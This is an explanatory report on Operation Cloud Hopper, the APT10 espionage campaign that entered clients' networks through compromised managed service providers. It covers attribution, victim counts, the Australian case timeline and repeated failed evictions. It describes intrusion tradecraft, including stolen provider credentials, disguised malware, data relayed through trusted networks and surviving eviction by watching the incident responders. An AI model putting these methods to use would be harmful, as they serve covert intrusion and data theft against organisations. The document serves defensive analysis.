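# Operation Cloud Hopper and the use of service providers as long-term routes into their clients

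## Managed service providers and the campaign against them

Operation Cloud Hopper was an espionage campaign against managed service providers, companies that run other companies' computer systems. The intruders broke into the providers, used the access they found there to enter customers' systems, and copied business and technical information. The British firms PwC UK and BAE Systems exposed and named the campaign in April 2017, and blamed it on a hacking group that researchers call APT10. In December 2018 the United States charged two alleged members of the group, and several governments tied the group to China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service.

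"APT" stands for "advanced persistent threat", researchers' term for a group that breaks into networks with some skill and then stays there. Each security company has its own names for the groups it tracks, so APT10 is also called Stone Panda, menuPass, Red Apollo, CVNX and POTASSIUM.

### What a provider does, and the access it holds

A managed service provider, or provider for short, is a company that runs other organisations' IT remotely. Its clients hand over background work so that they can focus on their own business. BAE Systems' *APT10* (2017) gives managing applications, cloud storage and the help desk as examples.

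Most of this work needs an administrator account, which can change systems and other people's accounts. A help-desk technician needs one to reset an employee's password, and an engineer needs one to install a security update on thousands of laptops. A client that outsources these jobs has to give the provider administrator accounts on the client's machines. It often leaves them active between jobs so that the provider can fix urgent faults without waiting for approval. Permission that stays active whether or not anyone is using it is called standing access. PwC UK and BAE Systems wrote in *Operation Cloud Hopper* (2017) that providers generally have "unfettered and direct" access to their clients' networks, and that they may also keep large amounts of client data on their own machines.

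One provider holds such access to many clients because it makes money by having the same staff look after all of them with the same tools. The staff often reach client systems through a jump server, a computer that connects the provider's network to the client's. *Inside the West's failed fight against China's 'Cloud Hopper' hackers* (Stubbs, Menn and Bing, Reuters, 2019) reports that Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), the American provider that figures most in the public accounts, had hundreds of customers, and that many of its compromised machines served several of them at once. *Ghosts in the Clouds* (Barry and Volz, Wall Street Journal, 2019) gives a higher figure for HPE's customers, thousands of companies in dozens of countries. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, compared the theft to taking the master keys to a whole apartment complex. The comparison is fair, but it leaves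 out that clients expect the provider to be on their systems, so an intruder who logs in with a provider's account looks like the provider at work.

Investigators use the term "foothold" for a machine or account that an intruder controls and can return to. Lateral movement is going from one compromised machine to others on connected networks, which in this campaign included the clients' networks. Exfiltration is moving stolen data out of the victim's network.

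APT10 sought the administrator access that managed service providers had to their clients' networks, and it mattered little whose building housed the servers. Newspapers often write "cloud provider" where investigators write "managed service provider", and the campaign's name encourages this. But a firm that only rents out storage need not have an administrator account on its clients' networks.

Managed service providers are one kind of supplier, meaning any outside firm or person an organisation engages. AI developers also use suppliers, including IT outsourcers, recruiting platforms, individual contractors and data-labelling vendors (firms that hire people to write, rate or correct the examples from which AI models learn). A developer's most valuable asset is probably its model weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model. Cloud Hopper is relevant to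 these companies because of how long it lasted. An intruder who can stay inside a supplier for years can break in before the client has anything worth stealing and wait until it does.

### Chronology

The oldest trace comes from Hewlett Packard (HP), HPE's predecessor. Stubbs and colleagues report that HP staff found malicious code on a company server in 2012, and that outside experts then found infections going back to at least January 2010. It is unclear whether those infections belong to Cloud Hopper, because Western officials told Reuters that several Chinese state-backed groups took part in the attacks. Sources told Barry and Volz that the hackers breached the mining company Rio Tinto through the Canadian provider CGI as far back as 2013, and described it as an early target and a kind of test case. According to the same article, APT10 was a serious problem at HPE by early 2014.

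Official starting dates are later and differ from one another. US prosecutors say 2014, while British officials go back only to 2016. *Malicious cyber activity targeting information technology managed service providers*, from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, dates the activity from at least May 2016. The investigators' wording accounts for most of the gap. PwC UK and BAE Systems judged it "almost certain" (more than 90%, on their scale) that APT10 was targeting several providers from 2016, but only "likely" (51 to 75%) that it had begun by 2014. The best single starting date is therefore 2014, though there is a fair chance that it is wrong.

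Kris McConkey, an investigator at PwC in London, came across the campaign by accident in early 2016, when his monitors showed a mass attack during a routine security audit of an international consulting firm. His team took it for a one-off, according to Barry and Volz, because the intruders had come in through a provider instead of attacking the firm directly. Then the team saw the same pattern at other clients. That September, security staff at Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms manufacturer, who had already fought off one wave of attacks, traced a new one to their company's connection with HPE. By then, HP had known about intruders for four years and had failed to keep them out.

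PwC UK and BAE Systems published their report on Operation Cloud Hopper in April 2017. US prosecutors allege that APT10 moved to new malware and new internet domains shortly afterwards. The group seems to have been reacting to the report.

A grand jury in New York indicted two Chinese nationals, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, on 17 December 2018, and the US government made the charges public three days later. Britain, Canada and the US State and Homeland Security departments issued statements that day, and Australia followed on the 21st. New Zealand and Germany also backed the accusation. American officials had initially hoped to name about half a dozen people, some with direct ties to Chinese intelligence, and to impose sanctions on Chinese entities. Former officials told Barry and Volz that the decision followed months of argument over disclosure and trade talks.

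On 30 July 2020, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2020/1127* (2020) put two men and one company on a sanctions list for Cloud Hopper, alongside Russian and North Korean names listed for other attacks. These were the EU's first sanctions against cyber-attacks, according to *EU imposes the first ever sanctions against cyber-attacks*, from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Those listed may not travel to the EU, their assets there are frozen, and nobody in the EU may make funds available to them. The Council renewed the sanctions in May 2026, and they now run to 18 May 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *8 non-EU countries align with EU cyber-sanctions* (2026).

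### Who did it, and how anyone knows

The usual summary, that Chinese intelligence hacked the providers, joins several claims for which the public evidence is of very uneven strength.

The firmest conclusion is that the campaign was the work of the group researchers already knew as APT10. Malware on a victim's machine contacts its operators by looking up a domain name, which the operators can point at different servers over time. PwC UK and BAE Systems mapped the domains in use in 2016 and found that they shared server addresses with one another and with much older domains, some of which the security company FireEye had published in 2014. They judged it highly likely (76 to 90% on their scale) that a single party ran all the domains. Such overlap links new break-ins to old ones, but it cannot show who pays the operators.

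The main evidence for those people's location is their working hours. The investigators plotted when APT10 registered domains, when it compiled its main malware (turned the source code into a working program), and when someone was actively working inside victims' networks. In UTC+8, China's time zone, the domain registrations fall within office hours, with a two-hour break at midday. The compile times look similar, and the live activity runs from about 08:00 to 19:00.

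These hours don't point only to China, since Taiwan, Singapore and Western Australia keep the same time. Anyone can also forge the compile time recorded in a file. The live activity is harder to fake because somebody has to be awake for it, and the long lunch is suggestive. However, the compile times of ChChes, a malware family the group used against Japanese organisations in a parallel campaign, did not fit Chinese office hours. PwC UK and BAE Systems suggested that the group was trying to confuse investigators, or that the program began as one developer's side project. Either may be true, but explanations of that kind could account for almost any exception.

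They also pointed to the choice of targets, which matched the industries in China's five-year plan and its "Made in China 2025" programme. This is the weakest part of the case, because the programme's ten industries are broad enough to fit the clients of almost any large provider. They include information technology, aerospace, new materials, power equipment and medicine.

The two firms described the attackers only as "China-based". The link to the Chinese state rests on government statements. In the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong* (2018), prosecutors allege that both men worked for a company in Tianjin, Huaying Haitai Science and Technology Development, and acted in association with the Tianjin State Security Bureau, the ministry's local arm. They allege that both men registered domains, that Zhu also carried out intrusions and recruited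 others, and that Zhang also built and tested malware. A Chinese business directory describes the company as a developer of e-commerce websites, according to the South China Morning Post's *APT10*. The prosecutors state the link to the bureau in a single clause and do not explain how they know this.

Britain was unusually open about how confident it was in each claim. In *UK and allies reveal global scale of Chinese cyber campaign*, the UK government said that APT10 was "almost certainly" responsible for the campaign and that it was "highly likely" that the group had an enduring relationship with the ministry. The government judged that the ministry itself was responsible, based on that assessment and "the broader context". Canada's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment, was similarly cautious about the link to the ministry. In *Canada and Allies Identify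 China as Responsible for Cyber-Compromise*, it found it almost certain that the culprits were actors "likely associated" with the ministry. Agreement among these governments is evidence for the attribution, but weaker evidence than the number of statements suggests, because the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand routinely share intelligence and may all have relied on the same material.

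The EU's decision does not attribute the campaign to the Chinese state, although it is sometimes cited as further confirmation that the state was behind it. The Council of the European Union listed Huaying Haitai, Zhang Shilong and Gao Qiang, a man the United States had not charged. It left out Zhu Hua, and in its reasons it mentioned neither the ministry nor the Chinese government. This is consistent with EU law, which treats sanctions on a person as separate from attributing an attack to a state, as the legal journal eucrim explains in *New Sanctioning Regime against External Cyber-Attacks*. When the Council updated its reasons in Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1078 (2026), it described the two men as linked to the APT10 "umbrella", a looser term than before, and still named no state body.

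China denies all the allegations. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Hua Chunying called the accusation a fabrication and said the government had never taken part in or supported the theft of commercial secrets, as Xinhua reported in *China firmly opposes groundless accusations on cybersecurity issue* (2018). In Xinhua's account, Hua did not address any of the specific allegations and accused the United States of large-scale cyber espionage.

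No court has tested these allegations. A grand jury hears only the prosecution, and it needs much less evidence to bring charges than a court needs to convict. Zhu and Zhang are each charged with one count of conspiracy to commit computer intrusions, one of conspiracy to commit wire fraud and one of aggravated identity theft, which together carry up to 27 years in prison. Both are probably in China, which has no extradition agreement with the United States. The US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* states that the defendants are presumed innocent and that the whole text consists of allegations. It remains the most detailed official account of the campaign, and much of what other writers state as fact about APT10's methods comes from it.

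Public evidence alone strongly supports the conclusion that a well-staffed group working from China carried out the campaign. The Ministry of State Security probably directed it, but outsiders have to take this largely on trust.

### How many victims

Published totals run from 14 to "thousands". Most of the spread comes from people counting different things.

| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
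|---|---|---|
| US Department of Justice | Victim companies in the provider campaign | at least 14, in at least 12 countries |
| Stubbs and colleagues | Providers they could name as compromised | 8 |
| Barry and Volz | Providers compromised | at least 12 |
| Barry and Volz | Firms that had relationships with those providers | hundreds |
| PwC UK and BAE Systems | Further victims within reach of a compromised provider | potentially thousands |

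The prosecutors list 14 companies as a minimum and describe them only by trade: a global financial institution, three telecommunications or consumer electronics companies, three manufacturers, two consultancies, and one company each in healthcare, biotechnology, mining, car parts and drilling. The charge is that APT10 got into computers "providing services to or belonging to" these companies, so some of the computers may have been the providers'. The prosecutors' country count is also a minimum. A year and a half earlier, PwC UK and BAE Systems had marked 15 countries on their map of APT10's targets, including Australia, Norway and South Korea, which the prosecutors do not mention. The prosecutors add Germany and the United Arab Emirates, so the two lists together cover 17 countries.

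The eight providers that Reuters named are HPE, IBM, Fujitsu, Tata Consultancy Services, NTT Data, Dimension Data, Computer Sciences Corporation and DXC Technology. They are not eight separate businesses, because DXC was formed in 2017 when HPE's services arm merged with Computer Sciences. The Journal's larger total includes CGI and the Finnish firm Tieto.

The Journal's figure of "hundreds" needs the most care. It refers to companies that had a relationship with a breached provider, including Rio Tinto, Philips, American Airlines, Deutsche Bank, Allianz and GlaxoSmithKline. The figure measures exposure, so it may include clients whose systems were never entered or from which intruders took nothing of value. American Airlines and Allianz both told the Journal that they had found no evidence of a compromise.

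Such statements are hard to weigh, because one would expect to find no evidence either in a network that was never breached or in one where the intruders had removed their traces. The US prosecutors allege that APT10 usually deleted the files it had gathered for removal, so that victims could not tell what had been taken. Stubbs and colleagues report that somebody had altered the logs at Ericsson. The number of clients that lost data is therefore unknown and may remain so. It is very probably above 14, and there is no public evidence that it reaches the hundreds.

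Accounts of Operation Cloud Hopper often mistakenly include victims of an earlier APT10 campaign covered by the same indictment. In that campaign, which began around 2006, APT10 sent deceptive emails directly to its targets and got into about 90 computers at more than 45 technology companies and US government agencies, including NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The Justice Department's press release announcing the charges makes the two campaigns easy to confuse because one long sentence lists the service providers, technology companies and government agencies together.

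Prosecutors allege that APT10 took personal data on more than 100,000 US Navy personnel from more than 40 computers. They describe the alleged theft in separate paragraphs, attribute it to neither campaign and do not say how the hackers got in. Tom's Hardware, in *Cloud Hopper Attacks Were Far More Effective Than Previously Thought*, nevertheless presented the Navy data as stolen in Cloud Hopper. Computing, in *Chinese 'Cloud Hopper' campaign targeting cloud providers was more extensive than admitted*, wrongly described the 14 unnamed companies as mostly providers, when prosecutors list companies such as banks and manufacturers.

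The mix-up matters most for the amount stolen. The "hundreds of gigabytes" often cited in accounts of Cloud Hopper is the prosecutors' figure for the earlier campaign. They give no total for the provider campaign, and Barry and Volz found that researchers and Western officials had none either.

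## From the provider's network into the client's, and out with the data

PwC UK and BAE Systems divide the route into six stages. APT10 broke into a provider, used the provider's access to enter clients that interested it, moved through their systems to the data it wanted, compressed the data, sent it back to the provider's network, and copied it from there to servers it controlled. Most of the activity a client could have noticed happened in the middle stages, when the intruders were already logged in as the provider.

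### Breaking into the provider

The break-in often began with an email. Stubbs and colleagues report that APT10 emailed a provider's employees to trick them into giving away passwords or installing malware. Some of these emails went to administrators with high-level access, according to Fox Business' *Major US companies breached, robbed, and spied on by Chinese hackers*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's investigation. At other times the group got in through contractors' systems, so providers could be exposed through their own suppliers, just as clients were exposed through their providers.

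The US prosecutors describe an email from the group's earlier campaign but quote none from the provider campaign, which they allege generally went through the same stages. The email went to employees of a helicopter manufacturer, appeared to come from a communications technology company, and had the subject line "C17 Antenna problems". An engineer in that industry would have had little reason to distrust it, since both the sender and the topic were plausible. The attached Word document installed malware when opened. The real sender had logged in from an address in Tianjin.

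The route could also start at a client. BAE Systems' *APT10 Operation Cloud Hopper* (2017) notes that the intruders moved from providers to clients "or vice-versa". A company could therefore be at risk because someone at another client of its provider had opened a malicious attachment.

The client could see none of this. The email went to another company's employee, and the malware ran on another company's computer.

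Once inside, the intruders looked for usernames, passwords and other credentials. The US Department of Justice alleges that the group disguised its malware as ordinary operating system files and used it to watch the provider's machines and steal credentials. Stubbs and colleagues found that the intruders at HP repeatedly took whole directories of credentials, enough to impersonate hundreds of employees. In most of the cases that PwC UK and BAE Systems investigated, the credentials stolen from providers came with administrator rights, sometimes over an entire network.

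After that, the intruders could often do without malware. *Intrusions Affecting Multiple Victims Across Multiple Sectors*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes impersonating users as the campaign's main method and malware as a secondary one. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Guidance regarding Malicious Targeting of MSPs* explains that client systems already trust common network management tools, so these tools hide an intruder better than malware does. Prosecutors allege that APT10 used this approach to enter computers on which no malware had previously been installed. Antivirus software had no malicious programs to detect on those computers.

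Because passwords can be changed, the intruders kept checking that the usernames and passwords they had stolen still worked. PwC's Kris McConkey called the group that did this the "Tuesday team". Another group often appeared a few days later to take the data, Fox Business reports. PwC UK and BAE Systems saw the intruders connect to several machines within several seconds and stay for as little as five seconds. An engineer repairing something stays longer, so a client could in principle have noticed these visits, but could easily have mistaken them for the provider's automatic monitoring, which also makes many brief connections.

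### Logging in to the client as the provider

Inside the provider's network, the intruders searched for customer data and, most of all, for jump servers. They were also particularly interested in machines that shared credentials between the provider's network and the client's. An intruder who stole a shared username and password on one side could log in on the other. CISA adds that many providers serve several clients from common infrastructure that they should keep separate, so one set of stolen credentials could lead to more than one client.

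The client's log of such a login would have shown an address belonging to the provider, an account the client had set up for the provider, a correct password, and a server the provider looked after. These details were accurate, and an engineer's routine work produced the same entry. Orin Paliwoda, an FBI agent who investigated the campaign, said the intruders "basically look like any other traffic".

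The time of day did not expose the group either. Its working day in China fell between 10:00 and 21:00 in Sydney, or an hour later in the Australian summer, so much of it overlapped with normal working hours there. In London the same hours run from midnight to late morning in winter, which looks more suspicious, but large providers employ engineers in several time zones so that someone is always available.

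To tell an intruder from one of the provider's engineers, a client would have had to compare each login with the work it had requested and query any that matched no open job. This is tedious, and a client that had outsourced its IT to spend less time on it was unlikely to make these checks.

The intruders entered only some of the clients they could reach. PwC UK and BAE Systems write that they picked clients matching APT10's interests, and describe the thefts as targeted. Some of the evidence from Ericsson supports this, because the intruders there searched for documents containing certain strings of characters, which suggests they knew what they were looking for. However, one source told Stubbs and colleagues that some of the intruders were like "drunken burglars" who got lost in corporate systems and seemed to grab files at random. People familiar with the operation thought that several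 teams with different skills and tasks were involved, which would explain both descriptions.

An internal HPE chart from mid-2017 gives some idea of the range of clients involved, listing investigations concerning Ericsson, the Finnish conglomerate Valmet, the Brazilian mining company Vale, the Swedish manufacturer SKF and the Swiss biotechnology firm Syngenta. ChemChina, a Chinese state-owned chemicals company, took over Syngenta that year. The timing is suggestive, but there is no public evidence of what the intruders wanted from Syngenta or whether they got it.

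A client that APT10 did not target would have seen no sign of the intrusion. It remained at risk, because the intruders could target it later, at any time while the provider's credentials still worked.

### Malware and unimportant machines

The intruders relied mainly on stolen credentials, but a password change could suddenly make those useless. Malware gave them a second way in. CISA found that they left it on key machines, which they used as relays or to gather data.

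PwC's *Operation Cloud Hopper Technical Annex* (2017) sorts the group's malware into "tactical" and "sustained". Tactical malware, such as EvilGrab, ChChes and RedLeaves, gains the first foothold. It is light and disposable, often arrives by email, and helps the intruders identify the machine they have landed on and move to a more important one. Sustained malware, such as Poison Ivy, PlugX and Quasar, keeps the access open for a long time and has many more functions. PlugX, for example, can take screenshots, record keystrokes and copy files, and its operators can add or remove functions while it is running.

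Sending a small program by email and putting a larger one only on selected machines suits a group that expects to lose some of its tools. The emailed program passes through many filters and reaches many people. Once a security company has a copy, it can update antivirus software to detect it. If the intruders lose the small program, they still have the larger one.

RedLeaves is hard to classify as either tactical or sustained. PwC's annex calls it tactical but also rich in features, and the main report by PwC UK and BAE Systems calls it tactical in one passage and sustained in another. According to FactorDaily's *China-based hacker group APT10 now targeting firms in India*, FireEye similarly divided the programs into first-stage and second-stage, and put BUGJUICE, probably its own name for RedLeaves, in the second stage. "Tactical" and "sustained" are best read as describing how the group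 used a program in a given case.

Clients had a better chance of noticing malware than a false login, because malware has to contact its operators. But prosecutors count about 1,300 domains that the group registered for the provider campaign, so clients could not keep up by blocking the known ones. Many of the domains were also hard to spot because they imitated legitimate sites, especially those from which Windows computers fetch updates. CISA did point out a detectable flaw in some of the malware, which sent its messages over the channel normally used for encrypted web traffic but without the usual encryption.

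APT10 chose two kinds of machine for its footholds. Some were valuable, such as security servers and the domain controllers that check logins for a whole Windows network. Whoever controls a domain controller that can change accounts has power over every computer on its network. Other machines did minor support jobs, and PwC UK and BAE Systems explain that administrators were less likely to pay attention to these. Somebody who suspects a break-in will probably examine the domain controllers first, so a foothold on an overlooked machine can survive the search. This is one reason the intruders could return after a provider had removed them.

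The intruders also made mistakes. On one machine they spent more than an hour trying to get PlugX to connect before they realised that the machine had no internet access. They then deleted the malware and everything that went with it. The lack of internet access defeated PlugX on that machine, but it would not have stopped someone with an administrator's password from copying the machine's files to a neighbouring computer that was online.

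### Taking the data out

The intruders compressed the data they wanted into archives, often split into several parts, and hid these in places such as the recycle bin. Prosecutors allege that the archives were also encrypted.

Next, APT10 moved the archives out of the client's network. It sent some directly to outside addresses. It sent others back to the provider, or to another victim whose network it could access, and collected them from there. PwC UK and BAE Systems describe this as "pushing" data from one network and "pulling" it from the next.

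Sending the stolen data out through the provider made the theft much harder to detect. Security staff look for large transfers from a company's file server to an unknown address abroad, but a large transfer to the company's own IT provider might be a backup. FireEye found, according to FactorDaily, that a client's defenders are likely to regard traffic to and from the provider as harmless.

Suppose APT10 takes design files from one client, moves them to a machine at a second client, and copies them from there to its own server. The first client has lost data, but its logs show only a transfer between networks it trusts. The second client's logs show a connection to a suspicious server, but none of its own files were taken. Neither company can see the whole theft without the other's logs, and the two may not know they share a provider.

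Fox Business reports that one firm discovered data from at least five separate companies on its network. The intruders also used other companies to disguise their communications. MITRE's *Proxy*, an entry in a public catalogue of hacking techniques, records that the group used the address of a global service provider to relay traffic between a victim and the malware's operators.

The provider was often in the best position to see the data leave. In 2015, investigators found at least four HP machines dedicated to the travel reservation company Sabre that were sending large amounts of data to an outside server. In early 2017, HPE's analysts saw signs of a break-in at Huntington Ingalls, the largest builder of US military ships. Computers at one of its subsidiaries were connecting to a foreign server that APT10 controlled. Those connections came from the client's side, so the client might have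 caught them too.

### One client over 245 days

The Australian Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, published the most detailed public timeline of a single client's compromise. Its report, *Compromise of an Australian Company via their Managed Service Provider*, covers the Australian arm of an unnamed multinational construction services company. The methods matched those that PwC UK and BAE Systems had attributed to APT10.

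| Date | Days since first login | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2016 | 0 | The provider's support account logs in to a domain controller from the provider's own address; 25 seconds later, PlugX is on the machine |
| October to early November | 12 to about 50 | PlugX appears on four workstations |
| 8 November | 50 | The intruders save a list of users, groups and computers |
| 25 November | 67 | They copy the account database from a second domain controller to workstation 4 |
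| 23 December | 95 | They reinstall PlugX on workstation 4, the base for most of their later activity |
| 4 January 2017 | 107 | They point the malware's domain at addresses that lead nowhere |
| March | 163 to 193 | ACSC receives a report of malware linked to APT10 |
| 25 April | 218 | RedLeaves replaces PlugX on workstation 4 |
| 3 May | 226 | The intruders save a new list from the directory |
| 4 May | 227 | They install RedLeaves on two more workstations |
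| 8 May | 231 | They run a tool that extracts saved passwords |
| 9 to 12 May | 232 to 235 | They install suspicious software on two domain controllers in another country |
| 22 May | 245 | They delete evidence from workstation 4 |

The first login is the earliest trace that investigators found, so the intruders may have been there before. ACSC does not explain how they gained access to the provider's account. Because the account was genuine and the address was the provider's, the login itself gave the company no reason for alarm. The 25 seconds suggest that whoever logged in knew in advance what to install and where.

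The malware, however, ran on a domain controller under the name "Corel Writing Tools Utility", as if it were part of a word processor. Domain controllers aren't used for writing documents, so anyone who reviewed new programs on that server could have found it the same day.

BAE Systems wrote that nothing about the campaign's techniques themselves should have made them hard to detect, while Rob Joyce, a senior adviser to the US National Security Agency, told Reuters that the hacking was hard to defend against. In the Australian case, Joyce is right about the login and BAE Systems about what came after it. But BAE Systems sells security services and was writing with hindsight. A company has to notice one odd program among the thousands running on its machines, and the company in this case apparently failed to do so for about six months.

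The list the intruders saved on 8 November showed them the users and computers of the company's wider global network, although they had come in through the Australian arm. It contained no passwords. The theft of the account database on 25 November was more serious, because a file of this type holds the details of every user and computer account, including encrypted passwords that ACSC judged an intruder could easily decrypt.

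From then on, the intruders probably no longer needed the provider. With the decrypted passwords, they could log in as the company's employees through the normal remote access system. If the company had cancelled the provider's account the next day, the intruders would have lost their original route but still had access. The second domain controller was one of the few in the worldwide company that could change accounts, and ACSC believes that the intruders put PlugX on it.

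ACSC lists no activity between 4 January and 25 April, a gap of 111 days. The gap does not show that the intruders had left, because they may have been inactive or may have logged in with stolen passwords and left no trace that investigators could recognise.

The intruders remained active for at least seven weeks after the agency was alerted in March. In May they used workstation 4 to reach 12 other servers and workstations, some of them outside Australia. This was not necessarily a failure, because investigators sometimes leave intruders in place until they can find every foothold and remove them all at once. ACSC does not say whether that happened here, but it reports that the company eventually dealt with the intrusion successfully, with help from an outside firm.

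The intruders changed malware on 25 April, three weeks after PwC UK and BAE Systems published their report. ACSC thought the change might have been a reaction to the report, which is consistent with the US prosecutors' allegation that the group switched to new malware at that time. RedLeaves took over on the ordinary workstation from which the intruders did most of their work, so in this case a program that PwC had classed as disposable served a long-term role.

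### What the intruders took

The Australian case is the best documented, and it shows clearly how the route worked. Its timeline records the intruders copying lists and passwords, and ACSC could not recover the account database the intruders had copied. The timeline mentions no stolen business files, so the case does not establish that any commercial secrets left the company.

Other accounts have the same gap. The US Department of Justice alleges that APT10 stole intellectual property and confidential business data through the providers, but does not describe any particular document. The theft of credentials, especially from HP, is the best documented. Credentials have little value in themselves, but they let the intruders continue their operation.

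There is more detail about what the intruders wanted from Ericsson than from any other client. According to Stubbs and colleagues, the intruders sometimes seemed to be after project management information such as schedules, and on another occasion went for product manuals, some of which were already public. A competitor might find the schedules useful, but the interest in public manuals suggests that the intruders could not always tell what was valuable.

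For most other named clients, reporters could establish only what the intruders could reach. At Rio Tinto they got into systems that held prospecting secrets, which one investigator told the Journal could help someone buy up land where mining companies plan to dig. It is not known what the intruders took. At Philips they reached systems that held medical research, and the company says it has dealt with the attempts so far.

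Executives at Huntington Ingalls were worried about data from the shipyard where the company builds nuclear-powered submarines. The company later said it was confident that none of its data had been breached through HPE or DXC. SKF said its investigations had not found that anyone had accessed commercially sensitive information. Sabre said it had lost no traveller data, but declined to comment on whether other data was affected. Investigators had seen large amounts of data leaving machines dedicated to Sabre, and Sabre's statement leaves open what that data was.

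Companies have an interest in playing down such losses, but many probably did not know what had been taken. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner finds nothing missing. The best evidence would have been the archives and the logs, but APT10 allegedly made a habit of deleting the archives, and somebody had altered the logs at Ericsson. In Australia, the intruders cleaned up the machine they had used most. In some cases investigators found malware only in a computer's working memory, which normally empties when the computer restarts.

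Even with complete logs, the client could not have told the intruders from the provider's staff by the logs alone, because the staff also used the provider's account to open folders and move files every day. The client would need the provider to identify its own sessions, which the provider might not be able to do if the intruders had also reached its records. Old logs may also be gone by the time anyone looks. In the Australian case, about six months passed between the first login and the report to ACSC, which advised the company to keep its logs for at least 18 months.

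In some cases the best remaining evidence of what was stolen may have been on another company's computers. The firm that found data from at least five others on its network may have been able to tell them part of what they had lost, but only by working out whose files they were and admitting that intruders had been in its own systems.

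## Why the intruders could return after each removal

Companies affected by Cloud Hopper found intruders and removed them, often more than once. The most thorough method was an eviction, a planned removal of all an intruder's known footholds at once. Removing them together matters because an intruder who loses one foothold learns that somebody is searching and can use the others to create more.

APT10 usually had several ways into a provider or client, and most removals seem to have closed only some of them. A single eviction therefore might not greatly reduce the group's chance of keeping its access through a given year, which is what matters to a group that wants long-term access.

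### Five years of evictions at HP

The oldest infections at HP dated from January 2010 or earlier, so the intruders had at least two years to spread before the company found malicious code in 2012. Even 18 months of logs, the amount ACSC later recommended to the Australian construction company, would not have covered the start of the intrusion.

According to Stubbs and colleagues, HP's security staff tracked the intruders, strengthened the company's defences and carefully planned and carried out an eviction from every foothold they knew about. The intruders came back, and the cycle continued for at least five years.

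In 2015 the FBI warned HPE that infected computers were communicating with an outside server. HPE then merged three existing investigations into one, called Tripleplay. The fact that they had been separate suggests that nobody had been looking at the intrusion as a whole until then.

According to a presentation to HPE's executives in late 2016, four years after the first discovery, intruders had compromised up to 122 systems that HPE managed and up to 102 more that it was about to hand over to DXC. These figures do not show how many of the systems still had intruders on them, but the problem was clearly large. DXC says that since its founding neither it nor any customer whose systems it controls has "experienced a material impact" from APT10 or any other such group. A company could truthfully say this with intruders still on its network, as long as they had done no serious damage.

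Access that lasted for years may have been a series of separate intrusions. A source told Reuters (2018) that the hackers got into HPE and IBM several times, in breaches lasting weeks and months. But the gaps between these breaches may have been shorter than they looked. Barry and Volz found that HPE was so overrun that it did not see the intruders re-enter clients' networks, even as it gave those clients the all-clear.

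The intruders may also not have been the same people each time, since several Chinese groups seem to have taken part in the attacks. Removing one group would have left another group's undiscovered footholds in place, and the second group's activity would have looked to HP's staff like the first group returning.

### Ericsson and the provider it could not clean

Ericsson suffered five intrusions between 2014 and 2017, and its security staff named their responses after types of wine. Pinot Noir was the response to the September 2016 intrusion. Public accounts trace only this intrusion to Ericsson's connection with HPE.

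Ericsson could do little about that route on its own. Its staff could delete malware from every Ericsson machine, but HPE's engineers still needed accounts on some of them, and whoever had stolen those accounts from HPE could log in again. Ericsson could have changed the passwords, but it would have had to give HPE the new ones, and intruders inside HPE could have stolen those too. Cutting the connection would have worked, but Ericsson would have lost the IT support it was paying for.

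PwC UK and BAE Systems observed that after APT10 reached a target through a provider, it kept using the provider's credentials even though it also stole others. This made sense for the group because a client could not safely replace the provider's credentials until the provider was clean.

HPE faced the same problem in reverse, because the intruders could also move from a client to its provider. A foothold that survived at any of HPE's hundreds of customers could have let them back into HPE after the company had removed them from its own network. No public account shows that this happened, but it would help to explain why such a large company failed for so long to keep them out.

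Ericsson's own machines were also hard to clean because some of the malware on its servers was signed with digital certificates stolen from big technology companies. Such certificates identify a program's publisher, so a search for software from unknown publishers would have missed these files.

### Passwords that still worked

Intruders with a stolen password can still log in after their malware is deleted. The intruders at HP had taken whole directories of credentials, so HP could not keep them out by changing a few passwords on infected machines. The "Tuesday team" that tested APT10's stolen passwords would have told the group which ones HP had not changed.

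Many companies make employees change their passwords every month or few months. This limits how long a stolen password is useful, but only if the thief cannot steal the next one. Secureworks' *BRONZE VINEWOOD Targets Supply Chains* (2019) describes how APT31, another group the company believes is based in China, extracted passwords from its victims' domain controllers about once every four weeks. Secureworks suspects the group timed this to keep up with password changes. There is no public evidence that APT10 kept such a schedule, but in the Australian case it copied the account database in November 2016 and tried to collect more passwords the following May.

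A company therefore has to change passwords and remove malware at the same time. If it changes the passwords first, malware that records keystrokes will capture the new ones. If it removes the malware first, the intruders can log in with the old passwords and install it again.

When someone logs in to a Windows network, the domain controller issues an electronic ticket that other machines accept as proof of identity. It protects these tickets with a key derived from the password of a special account, and an intruder who has stolen that key can try to forge tickets for other users. Changing the password once leaves the stolen key usable, because Windows keeps the account's previous password as well as the current one. Secureworks therefore recommends resetting the password twice during an eviction. It had seen APT31 try to forge tickets this way, although that attempt failed.

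Stolen details of a company's network can stay useful to intruders for longer than stolen passwords, because a company can change all its passwords in a weekend but needs more time to rearrange its whole network. When the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, investigated a break-in by APT40, another Chinese group, it found that the stolen data included network details as well as credentials. According to iTnews' *ASD forensics underpin global APT40 threat warning*, the agency thought that the network details could help an intruder get back in after the victim had blocked the original entry point. APT10 had saved similar lists of users and computers in the Australian case.

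### Intruders who watched the defenders

Several people familiar with the matter told Barry and Volz that the intruders at HPE also had access to its incident response team, the staff responsible for finding and removing them. One of these people said the intruders monitored the clean-up and then went back into the systems HPE had just cleaned.

This was probably the intruders' most valuable access. They could have learned from the team's messages which footholds it had found or missed, and when the next eviction would happen. Stubbs and colleagues report that the intruders took large amounts of data before HP's planned evictions, as one would expect if they knew the dates. But they may instead have noticed HP strengthening its defences and guessed that an eviction was coming.

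HPE disputes that it failed. Its spokesman, Adam Bauer, said the company had worked until it was confident that the intruders "were eliminated from the systems in question". That may be true of every system HPE cleaned, but the intruders could still have left a machine and later returned to it, as the source described.

PwC's investigators took more precautions. Kris McConkey's team worked on a secured floor with its own lifts. One group removed intruders while another studied the break-ins to predict where the hackers would go next. Responders at a compromised company also need computers and accounts separate from its network, because a locked floor doesn't protect messages sent over a network that intruders can read. The intruders' access to HPE's team suggests that the team lacked this protection, at least at first.

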